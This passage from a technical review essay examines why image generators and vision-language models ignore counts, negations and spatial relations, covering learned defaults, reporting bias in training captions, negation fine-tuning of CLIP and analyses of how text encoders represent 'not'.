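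The models scored 100% on a set of unaltered images and averaged 17.05% on the test images. They gave the usual answer 75.70% of the time. The 17.05% average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51%, no better than guessing. Without those questions, their average is 11.4%.

The models did worst on animals with an extra leg, counting the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time. Of their wrong answers, 94.14% gave the animal's normal number of legs. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later, reached 30.72% overall but only 4.76% on legs. Moondream-2B, a small model trained specifically to count, scored 74.36% on the same animals, so the extra legs were visible enough to count.

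Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the image encoder of a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71%, about the same as guessing, and called nearly all of the five-legged animals four-legged. They take this to mean that the language model overrides what the image encoder has detected. But the five-legged pictures were made by editing, so the probe may have learned to recognise traces of editing as well as legs.

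### Follow-ups from 2026

*CounterCount* repeated the basic experiment with 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5. Each question had four possible answers. The models averaged 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models got an altered image wrong, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced it about a third of the time.

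Alzahrani and colleagues found that the models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. Calling a parrot an "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the picture itself triggers the default. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points.

A more direct way to identify a default is to ask the model the question without showing it the image. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (Chen, Hu and Luo, 2026) found that a model's wrong answer about an altered image often matches the answer it favours with no image.

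It is unclear whether the models could count correctly if the default were weaker. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) sampled repeated answers from three models on *CDH-Bench* (2026), a set of 300 matched pairs of ordinary and odd images. Allowing eight attempts instead of one raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 percentage points. The paper presents this as evidence that the models had perceived the odd detail, but eight attempts would also help a model that was partly guessing.

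Worked examples are a better test. Wang, Wu and colleagues showed models other images with correct answers before asking the test question. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on altered images and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, both scores should have risen by similar amounts. The examples didn't consistently help with counting 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number. On that task, the models seem unable to count reliably.

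The examples may also have taught the models that odd images were common in this test. That would weaken the default without helping the models use the image better, and it could explain why accuracy on ordinary leg counts fell by about 6 points. But when Wang, Wu and colleagues gave no examples and instead blocked the parts of the image that identify the animal, Qwen3-VL 32B gained 14.2 points on counting. This supports the view that recognising the animal was interfering with counting.

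These results disagree in part with those of Vo and colleagues, who found that examples didn't help o4-mini. Wang, Wu and colleagues blame the examples, which were few and lacked variety. The models also differed, and GPT-4.1 did improve in the original study, from 9.52% to 25.27% on animal legs. When Vo and colleagues also warned o4-mini that the animal had an unusual number of legs, the share of usual answers fell from 97.25% to 13.04%. Its accuracy rose only to 8.30%, so suppressing the default was not enough to make it count correctly.

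*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that extra tools for examining an image help in some settings but don't reliably stop models from giving the usual answer. A vision-language model with such a default, when used to test image generators, may reject a correct picture of a five-legged dog.

### How strong does an instruction have to be?

An instruction might have a large effect and still leave most pictures following the default. Suppose that a generator draws 99 four-legged dogs for every five-legged one when the prompt is "a dog", and that adding "with five legs" multiplies the odds of five legs by 20. The odds are then 20 to 99, so five legs appear in 20 of every 119 pictures, or about 17%, up from 1%.

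Guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt. In an idealised version, a guidance scale of $w$ raises the prompt's factor to the power $w$:

$$\frac{P(\text{five legs})}{P(\text{four legs})} = \frac{1}{99}\times 20^{\,w}$$

With $w = 2$, the factor is squared to 400, so the odds become 400 to 99 and about 80% of the dogs have five legs. Real guidance only approximates this, because it adjusts the noise prediction at each step rather than the odds of a finished picture.

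The formula also shows that a strong default alone doesn't explain persistent failure. Generators often run at a scale of 4.5 or higher. At 4.5, four legs would remain more common only if the prompt's original factor were below about 2.8, because $2.8^{4.5}$ is roughly 99, enough to cancel odds of 99 to 1. In this idealised model, then, the words "five legs" must have very little effect on a generator that keeps drawing four.

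This could explain why Seedream 5 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 behave so differently. Both nearly always draw 10:10 when the prompt gives no time, but a written time may affect Seedream's clock hands much more than MAI's. The same reasoning applies to models that read images, except that the image supplies the factor. Five clearly visible legs should make "five" overwhelmingly likely, so a model that still answers "four" must be making little use of the image.

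### Which failures fit

The claim that defaults override instructions depends on four premises:

1. When the prompt leaves a detail open, the generator usually draws one particular version of it.
2. The generator has encoded the request for a different version.
3. It is able to draw that version.
4. When it fails, it usually draws the typical version.

The first and fourth premises are fairly easy to check from pictures alone, but they don't establish the second or third. MAI Image 2.5's clocks satisfy the first, third and fourth. The evidence for the second comes from other generators, which wrote the requested time on the dial but left the hands at 10:10.

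Learned defaults explain some failures from earlier sections reasonably well, such as the extra trees in city streets, the bread in bakeries and the cats that chase the mouse when the prompt asks for the reverse. These defaults probably come from the training images and captions. They don't explain chase scenes in which one of the animals is missing.

Learned defaults often don't explain why a generator includes an object the prompt excludes. A generator that puts an elephant in "a room without an elephant" is departing from its default, since the rooms it usually produces have no elephants.

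Learned defaults also poorly explain errors on large counts. There is no usual number of cups that would account for the errors when a prompt requests 12 to 30, although the starting noise may favour certain counts.

Some prompts are difficult even when they ask for nothing unusual. Lei and colleagues tested ten open generators on simple diagrams with abstract symbols, which reduces the influence of familiar scenes. The generators scored only 0.19 to 0.61 when the diagrams followed ordinary rules. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 under ordinary rules and 0.52 under altered ones, so most of its errors on these diagrams must come from trouble following either kind of rule.

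## The explanation from training captions

Learned defaults describe what a generator draws when an instruction has little effect. They don't explain why words such as "seven" and "without" have so little effect in the first place. One proposed reason is that training captions rarely use these words to describe the picture. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who write captions rarely mention counts, absences or positions. Researchers call this reporting bias.
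2. A model can connect such words with pictures only by training on captions that use them truthfully.
3. Collecting more captions of the same kind leaves the proportions unchanged.
4. Larger datasets and models will therefore not fix the failures on their own.

### How often captions mention a count or an absence

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched four sets of training text for number words, negations and spatial phrases, then read 100 matches of each type from each set to check whether the words described something visible in the image. "Jeans under $25", for example, contains "under" but no spatial relation. In LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images and the text websites attached to them, 8.8% of captions contained a number from two to ten, but only an estimated 1.7% gave a true count.

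| Training text | True counts | True negations | True spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO (captions by paid workers) | 10.4% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (mixed, partly written by GPT-4) | 6.0% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| Molmo (mixed, with detailed human captions) | 16.8% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are vision-language models, but LAION-2B bears directly on image generators because many of them trained on it.

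These estimates are rough, and the one for negation is probably too low. Kamath and colleagues searched only for "not" and "n't", which leaves out "no" and "without". *Pragmatic factors in image description* (van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott, 2016) used a longer list of negation words and found them in 0.54% of COCO captions, compared with 0.2% for the shorter search. In Flickr30K, a similar collection, "not" and "n't" made up only about 30% of the negation words. If LAION-2B has the same mix, the true share of its captions that contain negation would be closer to 0.3%.

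*Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found negation words in 0.704% of the 414 million captions in LAION-400M, a smaller web collection. This suggests an upper limit on how often captions say what a picture lacks, because many of the negation words had nothing to do with what was in the picture. One caption for a photo of ribs included the words "You will NOT fail with this technique".

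### Why people leave these things out

Kamath and colleagues explain the omissions with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Few readers care whether a photo shows six cats or "a group of cats", and counting them takes effort. "A cat left of a dog" may overemphasize the cat, and it leaves open whose left the writer means. Someone captioning a photo of a cat and a dog also has no reason to mention that it contains no parrots.

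Knowing that an object is absent usually provides little information about an image. Suppose that one desk photo in ten includes a lamp. Learning that a photo has a lamp gives $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, while learning that it has none gives $\log_2(10/9) \approx 0.15$ bits, about 22 times less. For the same reason, "without a lamp" in a training caption barely helps a denoiser predict the noise, because it rules out few of the likely pictures.

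People do mention an absence when it is surprising. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that someone might write that Queen Elizabeth "isn't wearing a dress" if she appeared in jeans, but not that she "isn't wearing jeans" if she appeared in a dress. Even then, people differ in whether they mention it. Flickr30K has descriptions of each image by five people, and in 86% of the images where anyone used a negation, only one person did.

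The negations also cover a narrow range of subjects. About 32% of those in Flickr30K concern people without shirts, and another 7% concern people without shoes. A model could learn from these captions that "without a shirt" goes with a bare chest and still not learn what "without" means in a phrase like "without a lamp".

Colour words are much more common than negations. "Black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION-2B captions, about 30 times the estimated share of true negations. Kamath and colleagues add that colours are easier to learn because they look similar on different objects. Black shoes and a black horse share a visible property, so a model can combine "black" with a new noun, whereas "no dogs" and "no lamps" share nothing visible. Because colour words and negations differ in both frequency and difficulty, comparing them can't separate the two effects.

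### Scaling up and asking for more

Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale helps by comparing 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The versions differed in size and training data, which ranged from 80 million to two billion images. Errors on ordinary object recognition fell steeply with scale. Errors on counting also fell, but so slowly that matching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Spatial errors did not fall, and negation errors stayed at about 87%.

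Each question in the negation test had four captions, such as "a photo of a car that is not red", and only one named an attribute the object lacked. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the OpenCLIP models in the main comparison scored 11.5% to 13.2% because they ignored "not" and picked captions that named attributes the object had.

Adding translated captions from other languages did not solve the problem either. The score rose from 11.5% to 15.5% on negation but fell from 43.4% to 23.3% on counting. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages leave out the same information, but the evidence is weak because they tested a model and did not examine the translated captions.

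Their evidence on instructions is stronger. They had paid writers describe the same 100 COCO photos under four sets of instructions, then counted the captions that truly contained each kind of information:

| Instructions | Counts | Negations | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's, with no request for any of these | 23 | 2 | 8 |
| LLaVA-1.5's, asking for counts and positions | 38 | 3 | 17 |
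| PixMo's (from Molmo), asking for counts and positions | 43 | 12 | 21 |
| New instructions, also asking for negations | 39 | 52 | 14 |

Because the photos were the same, the instructions must account for most of the difference. People can easily describe what is absent from a photo, but they don't do so unless asked. Requiring longer captions doesn't replace asking directly. When the researchers kept COCO's instructions and required at least 50 words, 25 of 50 captions included a count and 10 a spatial relation, but none included a negation.

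Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to train a large model on captions of this kind, so they ran a smaller test. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 more examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data, 6.9% of which involved counting, raised the score to 50.7%, so the extra counting examples added about 4 points.

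### Teaching CLIP with invented negations

If true negations are scarce, developers can write more. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. They also built NegBench, a test with 79,000 examples. On one of its photo collections, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption said only what was in the photo, but 3% when it said only what was not.

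A language model helped create the training data by suggesting objects that would suit each picture but were not mentioned in its caption. An object detector confirmed that these objects were absent from the picture, and the language model then wrote new captions that mentioned their absence. This produced about 30 million captions for matching with images and 40 million for multiple-choice training, in which one caption is right and three are wrong. The table gives CLIP's results on COCO photos, counting a search as successful if the right image is among the top five.

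| Extra training | Ordinary searches | Searches with a negation | Four-way multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on negated captions improved searches with a negation by 9.8 points, but training on the original captions alone improved them by 6.5. The multiple-choice test is better evidence, because training on the original captions lowered that score. CLIP's best multiple-choice score, 54.4%, came from training in the same format as the test, which made search performance worse than training on the original captions did. With the same data, NegCLIP, a version of CLIP already trained on word order, rose from 28.6% to 56.2%. Both models still got more than 40% of the questions wrong after training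 on tens of millions of negated captions.

Training captions may be part of the cause. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a negated caption often fits many images, while this kind of training treats only one of them as correct. For example, "a street with no dogs" fits most photos of streets, but training penalizes the model for matching the caption to any photo other than its own. *HANCLIP* (2026) proposes a different way to represent negation, but it still gains more on captions that mention both something present and something absent than on captions that mention only something absent.

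Park and colleagues used far fewer captions to make NegationCLIP, the encoder that barely changed Stable Diffusion 1.5's score on NegT2IBench. They wrote 147,000 captions about plausible but absent objects and another 82,000 from image questions answered "no". For one mid-sized version of CLIP, accuracy at choosing whether a caption should affirm or deny an object's presence rose from 66.9% to 79.6%. On a harder test, which involves picking the image that fits a phrase such as "a man not riding an elephant", accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 63.0%. Guessing would score 50% on both tests.

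For the smallest model, captions about random absent objects helped less (73.8% on the easier test) than captions about plausible ones (80.2%). The information calculation predicts this, because the absence of an unlikely object carries almost no information.

Park and colleagues also installed the new encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining the denoiser. On 107 prompts with negations, the share of correct pictures rose from 29.5% to 44.9%, as measured by a vision-language model that checked separately for the subject and the excluded content. By this measure, better captions can help a generator on some prompts, but most of its pictures were still wrong.

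### Rare words in a very large dataset

True counts and true negations make up a small percentage of LAION-2B, but at the estimated rates it still contains about 34 million true counts and 2 million true negations. NegationCLIP improved with only 229,000 negated captions, so a lack of examples in absolute terms can't be the whole problem.

The rarity of counts and negations in captions may matter less than how seldom they are needed to identify the image. CLIP can match most captions without using word order, and it can likewise match "two dogs on a beach with no people" from "dogs" and "beach" alone. Kamath and colleagues note that counts and negations, when they do appear, usually add to a caption that already identifies the image. Ignoring them therefore barely raises the training loss, however many such captions the data contains. Ignoring negation raises the loss more when the model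 trains on a concentrated set of negated captions, especially if the wrong alternatives differ only in the negation.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how performance depends on frequency. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training datasets and compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. Each tenfold increase in frequency went with roughly the same gain in performance. If a concept appears in a share $s$ of a dataset with $N$ captions, the pattern is

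$$A = a + b\log_{10}(sN) = a + b\log_{10}s + b\log_{10}N,$$

where $A$ is performance and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Doubling the dataset adds $b\log_{10}2$ for every concept, rare or common. More data would therefore improve negation, but it would never close the gap with "black", because the gap depends only on the two shares. The gains would also be very expensive. If each tenfold increase added 10 percentage points, going from 40% to 90% would take 100,000 times as much data.

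This changes the argument's conclusion from "scale will not help" to "scale will help too slowly", which fits Kamath and colleagues' results for counting but not their flat results for spatial relations. In a dataset of 80 million captions, "black" would appear about 2.6 million times, slightly more often than true negations appear in two billion captions. If only frequency mattered, the largest OpenCLIP models should handle "not" about as well as models trained on the smallest datasets handle "black". A model that nearly always ignores "not" after training on two billion images probably has another problem too.

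Udandarao and colleagues do support the claim that more web data keeps the same proportions. Concept frequencies in four of the datasets correlated at between 0.63 and 0.97, although their makers had collected and filtered them in different ways. But the study says little directly about counting or negation. Its concepts for image generation were nouns, and its main charts for generators rate how attractive the pictures are. (Measures of how well pictures match the prompt showed similar trends.)

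*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* reports that small numbers are both more common in LAION-2B and easier for Stable Diffusion 3 to draw. Frequency seems to explain this, but larger numbers would be harder to draw even if they were equally common. To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained small generators from scratch on pictures of one to ten spheres. They supplied the number as a code, which ruled out problems with caption wording. Some training sets had the same number of pictures for each count. Others copied the web's imbalance, with 22,550 pictures of one sphere and 3,000 of ten in a set of 100,000.

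The imbalance made little difference. With 2,000 pictures, the models memorised the training set. With 10,000 or 50,000, they could no longer memorise it and had not yet learned to count, so accuracy fell sharply. With 100,000, accuracy recovered, whether or not the set was balanced. Placing the training spheres in fixed regions raised accuracy at every size. In this simple setting, the total amount of data and the complexity of the layout mattered more than how rare a number was. Realistic scenes may need far more data, and in another experiment models still made counting errors even after training on 500,000 balanced examples.

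### Mice that never chase cats

A word can be common in captions and still be hard to learn if it always appears with the same things. "Chasing" is an ordinary verb, but cats usually do the chasing and mice usually run away. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, describe this unevenness with two measures. Completeness is the share of objects that appear at least once in each role. Balance measures how evenly an object is spread across the roles. For an object that fills role $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its pictures, with $M$ possible roles, it is

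$$\text{balance} = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\log p_i.$$

A mouse that chases in half its pictures and flees in the other half has a balance of 1. The balance is about 0.47 if it flees in nine out of ten pictures, and 0 if it always flees.

Chang and colleagues trained generators on pairs of icons, one above the other, and tested them on pairs they had not seen. When every icon appeared equally often at the top and the bottom, the models reached perfect accuracy, even though the training set covered fewer of the possible pairs than some sets on which models failed. When some icons never appeared in one of the positions, accuracy never reached 100%, and with small sets of icons it stayed below 50%.

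A repeat of the test used photographs of household objects side by side. Of two training sets that each covered just under half of the possible arrangements, the uneven one led to 18.75% accuracy and the complete, balanced one to 48.64%. The trend was not perfectly smooth, since a complete but unbalanced set gave only 10.17%. The full collection was also small, with 308 photos. In a sample of the generated pictures, the most common result, at 41.9%, was the right objects in the wrong order.

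Uneven pictures did more harm than uneven grammar in the captions, which for the icons mostly just delayed learning. This is a problem for an explanation based only on reporting bias, because better captions can't supply pictures of mice chasing cats if the dataset has almost none. Pictures of large groups are also scarce. Kamath and colleagues noticed that COCO has few photos with more than two of the same object, and Vatsa and colleagues put scenes with more than five objects at under 2% of training samples.

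Later work supports the emphasis on variety over quantity. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that image-recognition models handle new combinations better when they train on a wider variety of combinations, but not when they simply train on more data. In the experiments with spheres, accuracy on withheld combinations of colour and number, or of colour and position, fell as the researchers withheld more of them, and it fell most for spatial relations. These results agree only in part with the later work, because more data did help, though not enough to make up for many missing combinations. Wang and colleagues' small generators, which learned relations from only 10,000 balanced pictures, also suggest that variety can matter more than scale.

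Captions that combine several of these details are rarer still. Vatsa and colleagues estimate how often this happens by multiplying the frequencies of the individual details. With Kamath and colleagues' figures, a true count, a negation and a spatial relation would appear together in about 34 of LAION-2B's two billion captions. The real number is probably higher, because a writer who gives one such detail is more likely to give another.

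### Have machine-written captions removed the shortage?

Many developers no longer rely on the text that websites supply. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) showed that further training on machine-written captions improved a generator on every measure. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that mixing machine-written captions with the originals made pictures match their prompts better. Zeng and colleagues had a vision-language model write five captions for each image, which worked better than one.

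These captions contain much more detail than the original web text. *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025) found that they named about 20 times as many of the objects it looked for. But a caption can name more objects without counting them or mentioning which ones are missing. The models that write the captions learned from human text, so they can inherit its reporting bias. In LLaVA-1.5's data, much of which GPT-4 wrote, true negations are about 14 times as common as in LAION-2B but still make up only 1.4%.

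Machine-written captions can also be wrong. Only about half of the captions with number words in LLaVA-1.5's data gave the correct count, compared with nearly all in COCO. Kamath and colleagues also found many false counts and positions, such as "left of" for an object on the right. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) found that accurate captions help a generator more than complete ones, so a caption with the wrong number may do more damage than one with no number.

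Some errors come from how developers prepare the images. Zeng and colleagues crop each picture to a square, and a caption of the full picture may name objects that the crop removes. A generator trained on such pairs learns that a named object need not appear. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by captioning each picture after cropping it.

Newer models probably write more accurate captions. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, the larger version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.7% on spatial relations and 48.9% on counts. Qwen2-VL, a later model, scored 98.3% and 85.8%, but only 56.1% on negation. Developers also tend to check for the details that people mention. *GPIC* (2026), a large image collection for training generators, judges captions by comparing their counts and positions with a human caption, but skips these details if the human left them out.

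Detailed machine-written captions have therefore probably added many more examples of small counts and ordinary relations than of negation. Current generators show a similar pattern. Qwen-Image-2512, for example, usually draws the right number of objects when asked for six or fewer, but it also usually draws what the prompt excludes. This is only a correlation, because text encoders, denoisers and training methods improved over the same years. A direct test would train one generator twice on the same images, with captions that differ only in whether they say which plausible objects are absent.

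## The explanation from the text encoder

Better captions can teach a generator what "without" means only if the denoiser receives different encodings of "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp". The text encoder is the first stage that could lose this difference. According to this explanation, it preserves the nouns in a prompt but loses the logic that connects them. The encoding then indicates that the prompt mentions a desk and a lamp, or a mouse and a cat, but not which object to leave out or which animal is chasing the other.

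There are three versions of this claim, and they have different consequences:

1. The information is absent. The two desk prompts get practically the same vectors, and no denoiser can recover the difference.
2. The information is present, but comparing similarity can't read it. This would explain why CLIP is a poor judge of whether a picture matches a caption.
3. The information is present, but the denoiser doesn't use it. A better encoder would then change little by itself.

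The mathematical arguments are about similarity scores, so they apply directly to CLIP as a judge and only indirectly to generators.

### A contradiction with a cat and a dog

CLIP scores a caption against an image by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, asked whether such a model could be perfectly logical, meaning that it would score every true caption 1 and every false one −1, including captions built with "not", "and" and "or".

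An image's vector and a caption's vector cannot always point in the same direction when the caption is true of the image and in opposite directions when it is false. A photo of a cat and a photo of a dog are enough to show this. The caption "a cat or a dog" is true of both photos, so all three vectors must point in the same direction. "A cat" is true of the cat photo, so that caption's vector must point in the same direction too. But "a cat" is false of the dog photo, so its vector must also point in the opposite direction.

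The proof holds for any training data and any number of dimensions, but it assumes that scores must be perfect. Brody leaves open what happens if they can be imperfect. In this example, the contradiction then disappears. On a circle, "a cat" can go at 0°, the cat photo at 45°, "a cat or a dog" at 90°, the dog photo at 135° and "a dog" at 180°. Every true caption is then 45° from its photo and scores 0.71, while every false one is 135° away and scores −0.71.

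### Four conditions for an ideal CLIP

In *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), Kang, Song and colleagues set a weaker requirement, mostly that the right caption score higher than the wrong one by any margin. They assume perfect encoders, vectors of length 1, and a small set of objects with one representative image and one text each. An ideal CLIP would have to represent basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. According to the abstract, no CLIP embedding space can do any two of these at once, but the proofs show only that representing basic content conflicts with each of the other three.

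The binding proof starts from a picture of two objects. Its vector should be close to the vectors of both objects and far from all others, and the best choice is their sum, rescaled to length 1. A colour adds a vector of its own, which gives

$$(\text{car}+\text{red})+(\text{ball}+\text{black})=(\text{car}+\text{black})+(\text{ball}+\text{red}).$$

An image of a red car with a black ball therefore gets the same vector as an image of a black car with a red ball, so every caption matches both equally well. A related argument is that representing where an object is in the frame conflicts with representing which side of another object it is on.

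For negation, the proof places the vector for "not chair" as far as possible from photos of chairs, so it points exactly opposite the vector for "chair". Suppose the vectors for 11 objects are spread evenly, so that any two have a cosine of −0.1. "Not chair" and "not penguin" should be more alike than "chair" and "penguin", because a photo of almost anything else fits both negated captions. But reversing two vectors doesn't change the angle between them, so both pairs have a cosine of −0.1.

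These proofs have a gap. The conditions require only that some scores exceed others, while the proofs use the vectors that maximise a particular sum. Less extreme vectors can meet the conditions. For example, "not chair" could be an equal mix of the reversed "chair" vector and a new direction shared by all negated captions:

| Pair | Exact reversal | Reversal plus shared direction |
|---|---|---|
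| "chair" and "penguin" | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| "not chair" and "not penguin" | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| "not chair" and a penguin photo | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| "not chair" and a chair photo | −1.00 | −0.71 |

The mixed vectors meet every condition that Kang and colleagues set for negation. The binding condition is also easy to meet because it only requires the vectors to differ, so a tiny component that depends on which object is red would be enough. When the researchers added random noise to the vectors, the two colour arrangements still had very similar but not identical vectors. The argument gives a good reason to expect binding and negation to produce only small differences in CLIP's vectors, but it doesn't show that retraining could never enlarge them.

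### Evidence that CLIP encodes "not"

Experiments on CLIP itself do find such differences. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) traced which internal vectors affected CLIP's answers when it handled a negation correctly. In the earliest layers of the text encoder, the effect came almost entirely from the vector at the negation word's position. Vectors at the end of the caption had an effect only in later layers.

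*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* trained a simple classifier on CLIP's internal vectors for 4,000 captions and their negated versions. At the fourth layer of the text encoder, the classifier distinguished the originals from the negated versions with at least 99% accuracy in all three CLIP models tested. The vectors therefore contain some information about negation, but the classifier could have succeeded just by detecting a word like "no", without information about what it applies to. Distinguishing "a desk without a lamp" from "a lamp without a desk" would be a harder test.

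*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the trace affects how CLIP ranks photos. CLIP was good at detecting objects. When a caption named an object, CLIP scored the photo containing it above the photo without it in 88% of comparisons. But it typically ranked photos in nearly the same order for pairs of captions like "a lamp" and "no lamp" (rank correlation 0.94). For captions like "no lamp", it scored the photo without the object higher in only 12% of comparisons, whereas guessing would give 50%.

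To find out why, they split each negated caption's vector into a part along the object's own vector and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$t_{\text{no lamp}} = a\,t_{\text{lamp}} + r.$$

A photo's score is then $a$ times its ordinary lamp score, plus its score with $r$. The first term dominates, so photos with lamps rank highest. When Alshehri and colleagues multiplied $r$ by larger and larger numbers, accuracy rose from 12% to about 66%, which shows that the negation was in the vector but was too weak to affect the ranking.

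This only partly supports the second version of the encoder claim. Even the amplified signal was wrong in about a third of comparisons. For "neither an umbrella nor a person", the remainder favoured photos containing the excluded objects, and amplifying it didn't help. CLIP's vectors seem to encode simple negation weakly and joint exclusion incorrectly.

### What a "not" direction can do

Alshehri and colleagues also subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" and got a similar direction for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. That direction alone can't represent negation correctly when photos are scored by their similarity to a caption. If one photo shows only a lamp and another only a chair, the chair photo should score higher for "no lamp" and the lamp photo should score higher for "no chair". But adding the same vector to "lamp" and to "chair" changes the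 difference between the two photos' scores by the same amount each time. If that change is large enough to put the chair photo ahead for "no lamp", it also raises the chair photo's score relative to the lamp photo's for "no chair", where the chair photo should score lower.

To work, negation therefore needs a part that depends on the object. CLIP seems to have such a part, because swapping the remainders between objects reduced their accuracy to chance.

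*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem* shifted the caption's vector along its classifier's direction, towards "negated", at every layer of the encoder, so that later layers could combine the shift with the rest of the caption. It tested this on 900 short searches of 25,000 photos, such as one for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. This steering raised the share of searches with a correct top result from 44.9% to 54.3%, according to a vision-language model that checked the scene and the exclusion separately. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on a large set of negated captions reached 53.1%, but a second judge put it slightly ahead, so the two methods are about equal. Steering needed only 4,000 pairs of captions and no images, which suggests that much of what fine-tuning teaches was already available in CLIP.

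### Treating an exclusion as a region

Countless different pictures fit "not a cat", so a single point seems a poor way to represent it. In *SpaceVLM*, Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) instead represent "a dog but not a cat" as the region close to "a dog" but not close to "a cat". They also offer a proof that no single vector can represent negation, but it shows only that no vector can score well above zero with every kind of non-cat photo. A vector that scores about zero with those photos and well below zero with cat photos would still separate cats from non-cats.

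Their own method in fact ends with a single vector, the direction through the middle of the region. Let $e_a$ and $e_n$ be the vectors for the wanted and unwanted content, $\theta$ the angle between them and $\alpha$ the radius of each neighbourhood. The direction is

$$d = \frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)\,e_a-\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)\,e_n}{\sin\theta}.$$

If $e_a$ and $e_n$ have a cosine of 0.8 and the neighbourhoods extend to a cosine of 0.9, then $d \approx 1.16\,e_a - 0.21\,e_n$, which moves the caption about 7° past "a dog", away from "a cat". This calculation follows the paper's pseudocode. The equation in its main text has a plus sign, which doesn't fit the geometry.

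This small move had a large effect on the multiple-choice test from NegBench, which uses COCO photos:

| What the correct caption mentions | CLIP | CLIP with SpaceVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Only things that are present | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Something present and something absent | 38.4% | 50.0% |
| Only something absent | 6.6% | 71.8% |
| All questions | 39.2% | 66.3% |

A separate language model first split each caption into a wanted and an unwanted part, both worded positively. CLIP never had to process the negation, so the improvement doesn't show that it understood "not". *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) also leaves the parsing to a separate text model, which has only about two million parameters. Its method raised another version of CLIP from 24.8% to 82.4% on the same test. The paper's best scores depend on comparing the answer options with one another,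 which isn't possible when a generator receives a single prompt. Both methods show that CLIP's similarity scores are good enough to exclude an object once another model has identified which object to exclude.

Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues also tried their SpaceVLM vector in GALIP, an image generator that reads one CLIP vector for the whole prompt. They used the 107 negated prompts that Park and colleagues wrote to test NegationCLIP. A separate vision-language model judged that 27.3% of pictures made with the ordinary CLIP vector showed the subject and left out the excluded content. NegationCLIP raised this to 44.5%, and SpaceVLM raised it to 59.7%, which still left about 40% of the pictures wrong. Because the researchers changed only the text vector, many of GALIP's failures must have come from the vector it normally receives.

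### Why the proofs don't settle the matter for generators

Unlike GALIP, most current generators read a list of vectors, one for each token. SpaceVLM doesn't yet work with such a list, and the binding proof doesn't apply to one. Adding up the vectors for "red", "car", "black" and "ball" loses the pairing between colours and objects, but a list can keep it because each vector also carries information about its token's position and neighbours.

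Kang and colleagues provide some evidence that the separate vectors hold more information than the summary. On a four-way test of spatial relations, CLIP scored 30.5%, and a small network trained on its two summary vectors scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing. A network trained on comparisons between every text token and every image patch scored 48.6%, and it reached 62.6% when the researchers also replaced words such as "left of" with fixed codes. Some of the gain must come from the image patches, which preserve positions. The improvement on negation was smaller. The best version of the method scored 48.6% on the COCO questions from NegBench, compared with 41.5% for the CLIP model it was built on.

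Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium receives both a list of token vectors and a CLIP summary vector, so their effects can be compared within one model. Yue and Vance kept the starting noise fixed and gave the generator "two" in some inputs and "four" in others. When they changed the number in all the CLIP inputs, the larger number produced more objects in 85% of the pairs whose counts differed. When they changed only the summary vector, it did so in 56%, close to chance. This generator therefore relies mainly on the token vectors for small numbers.

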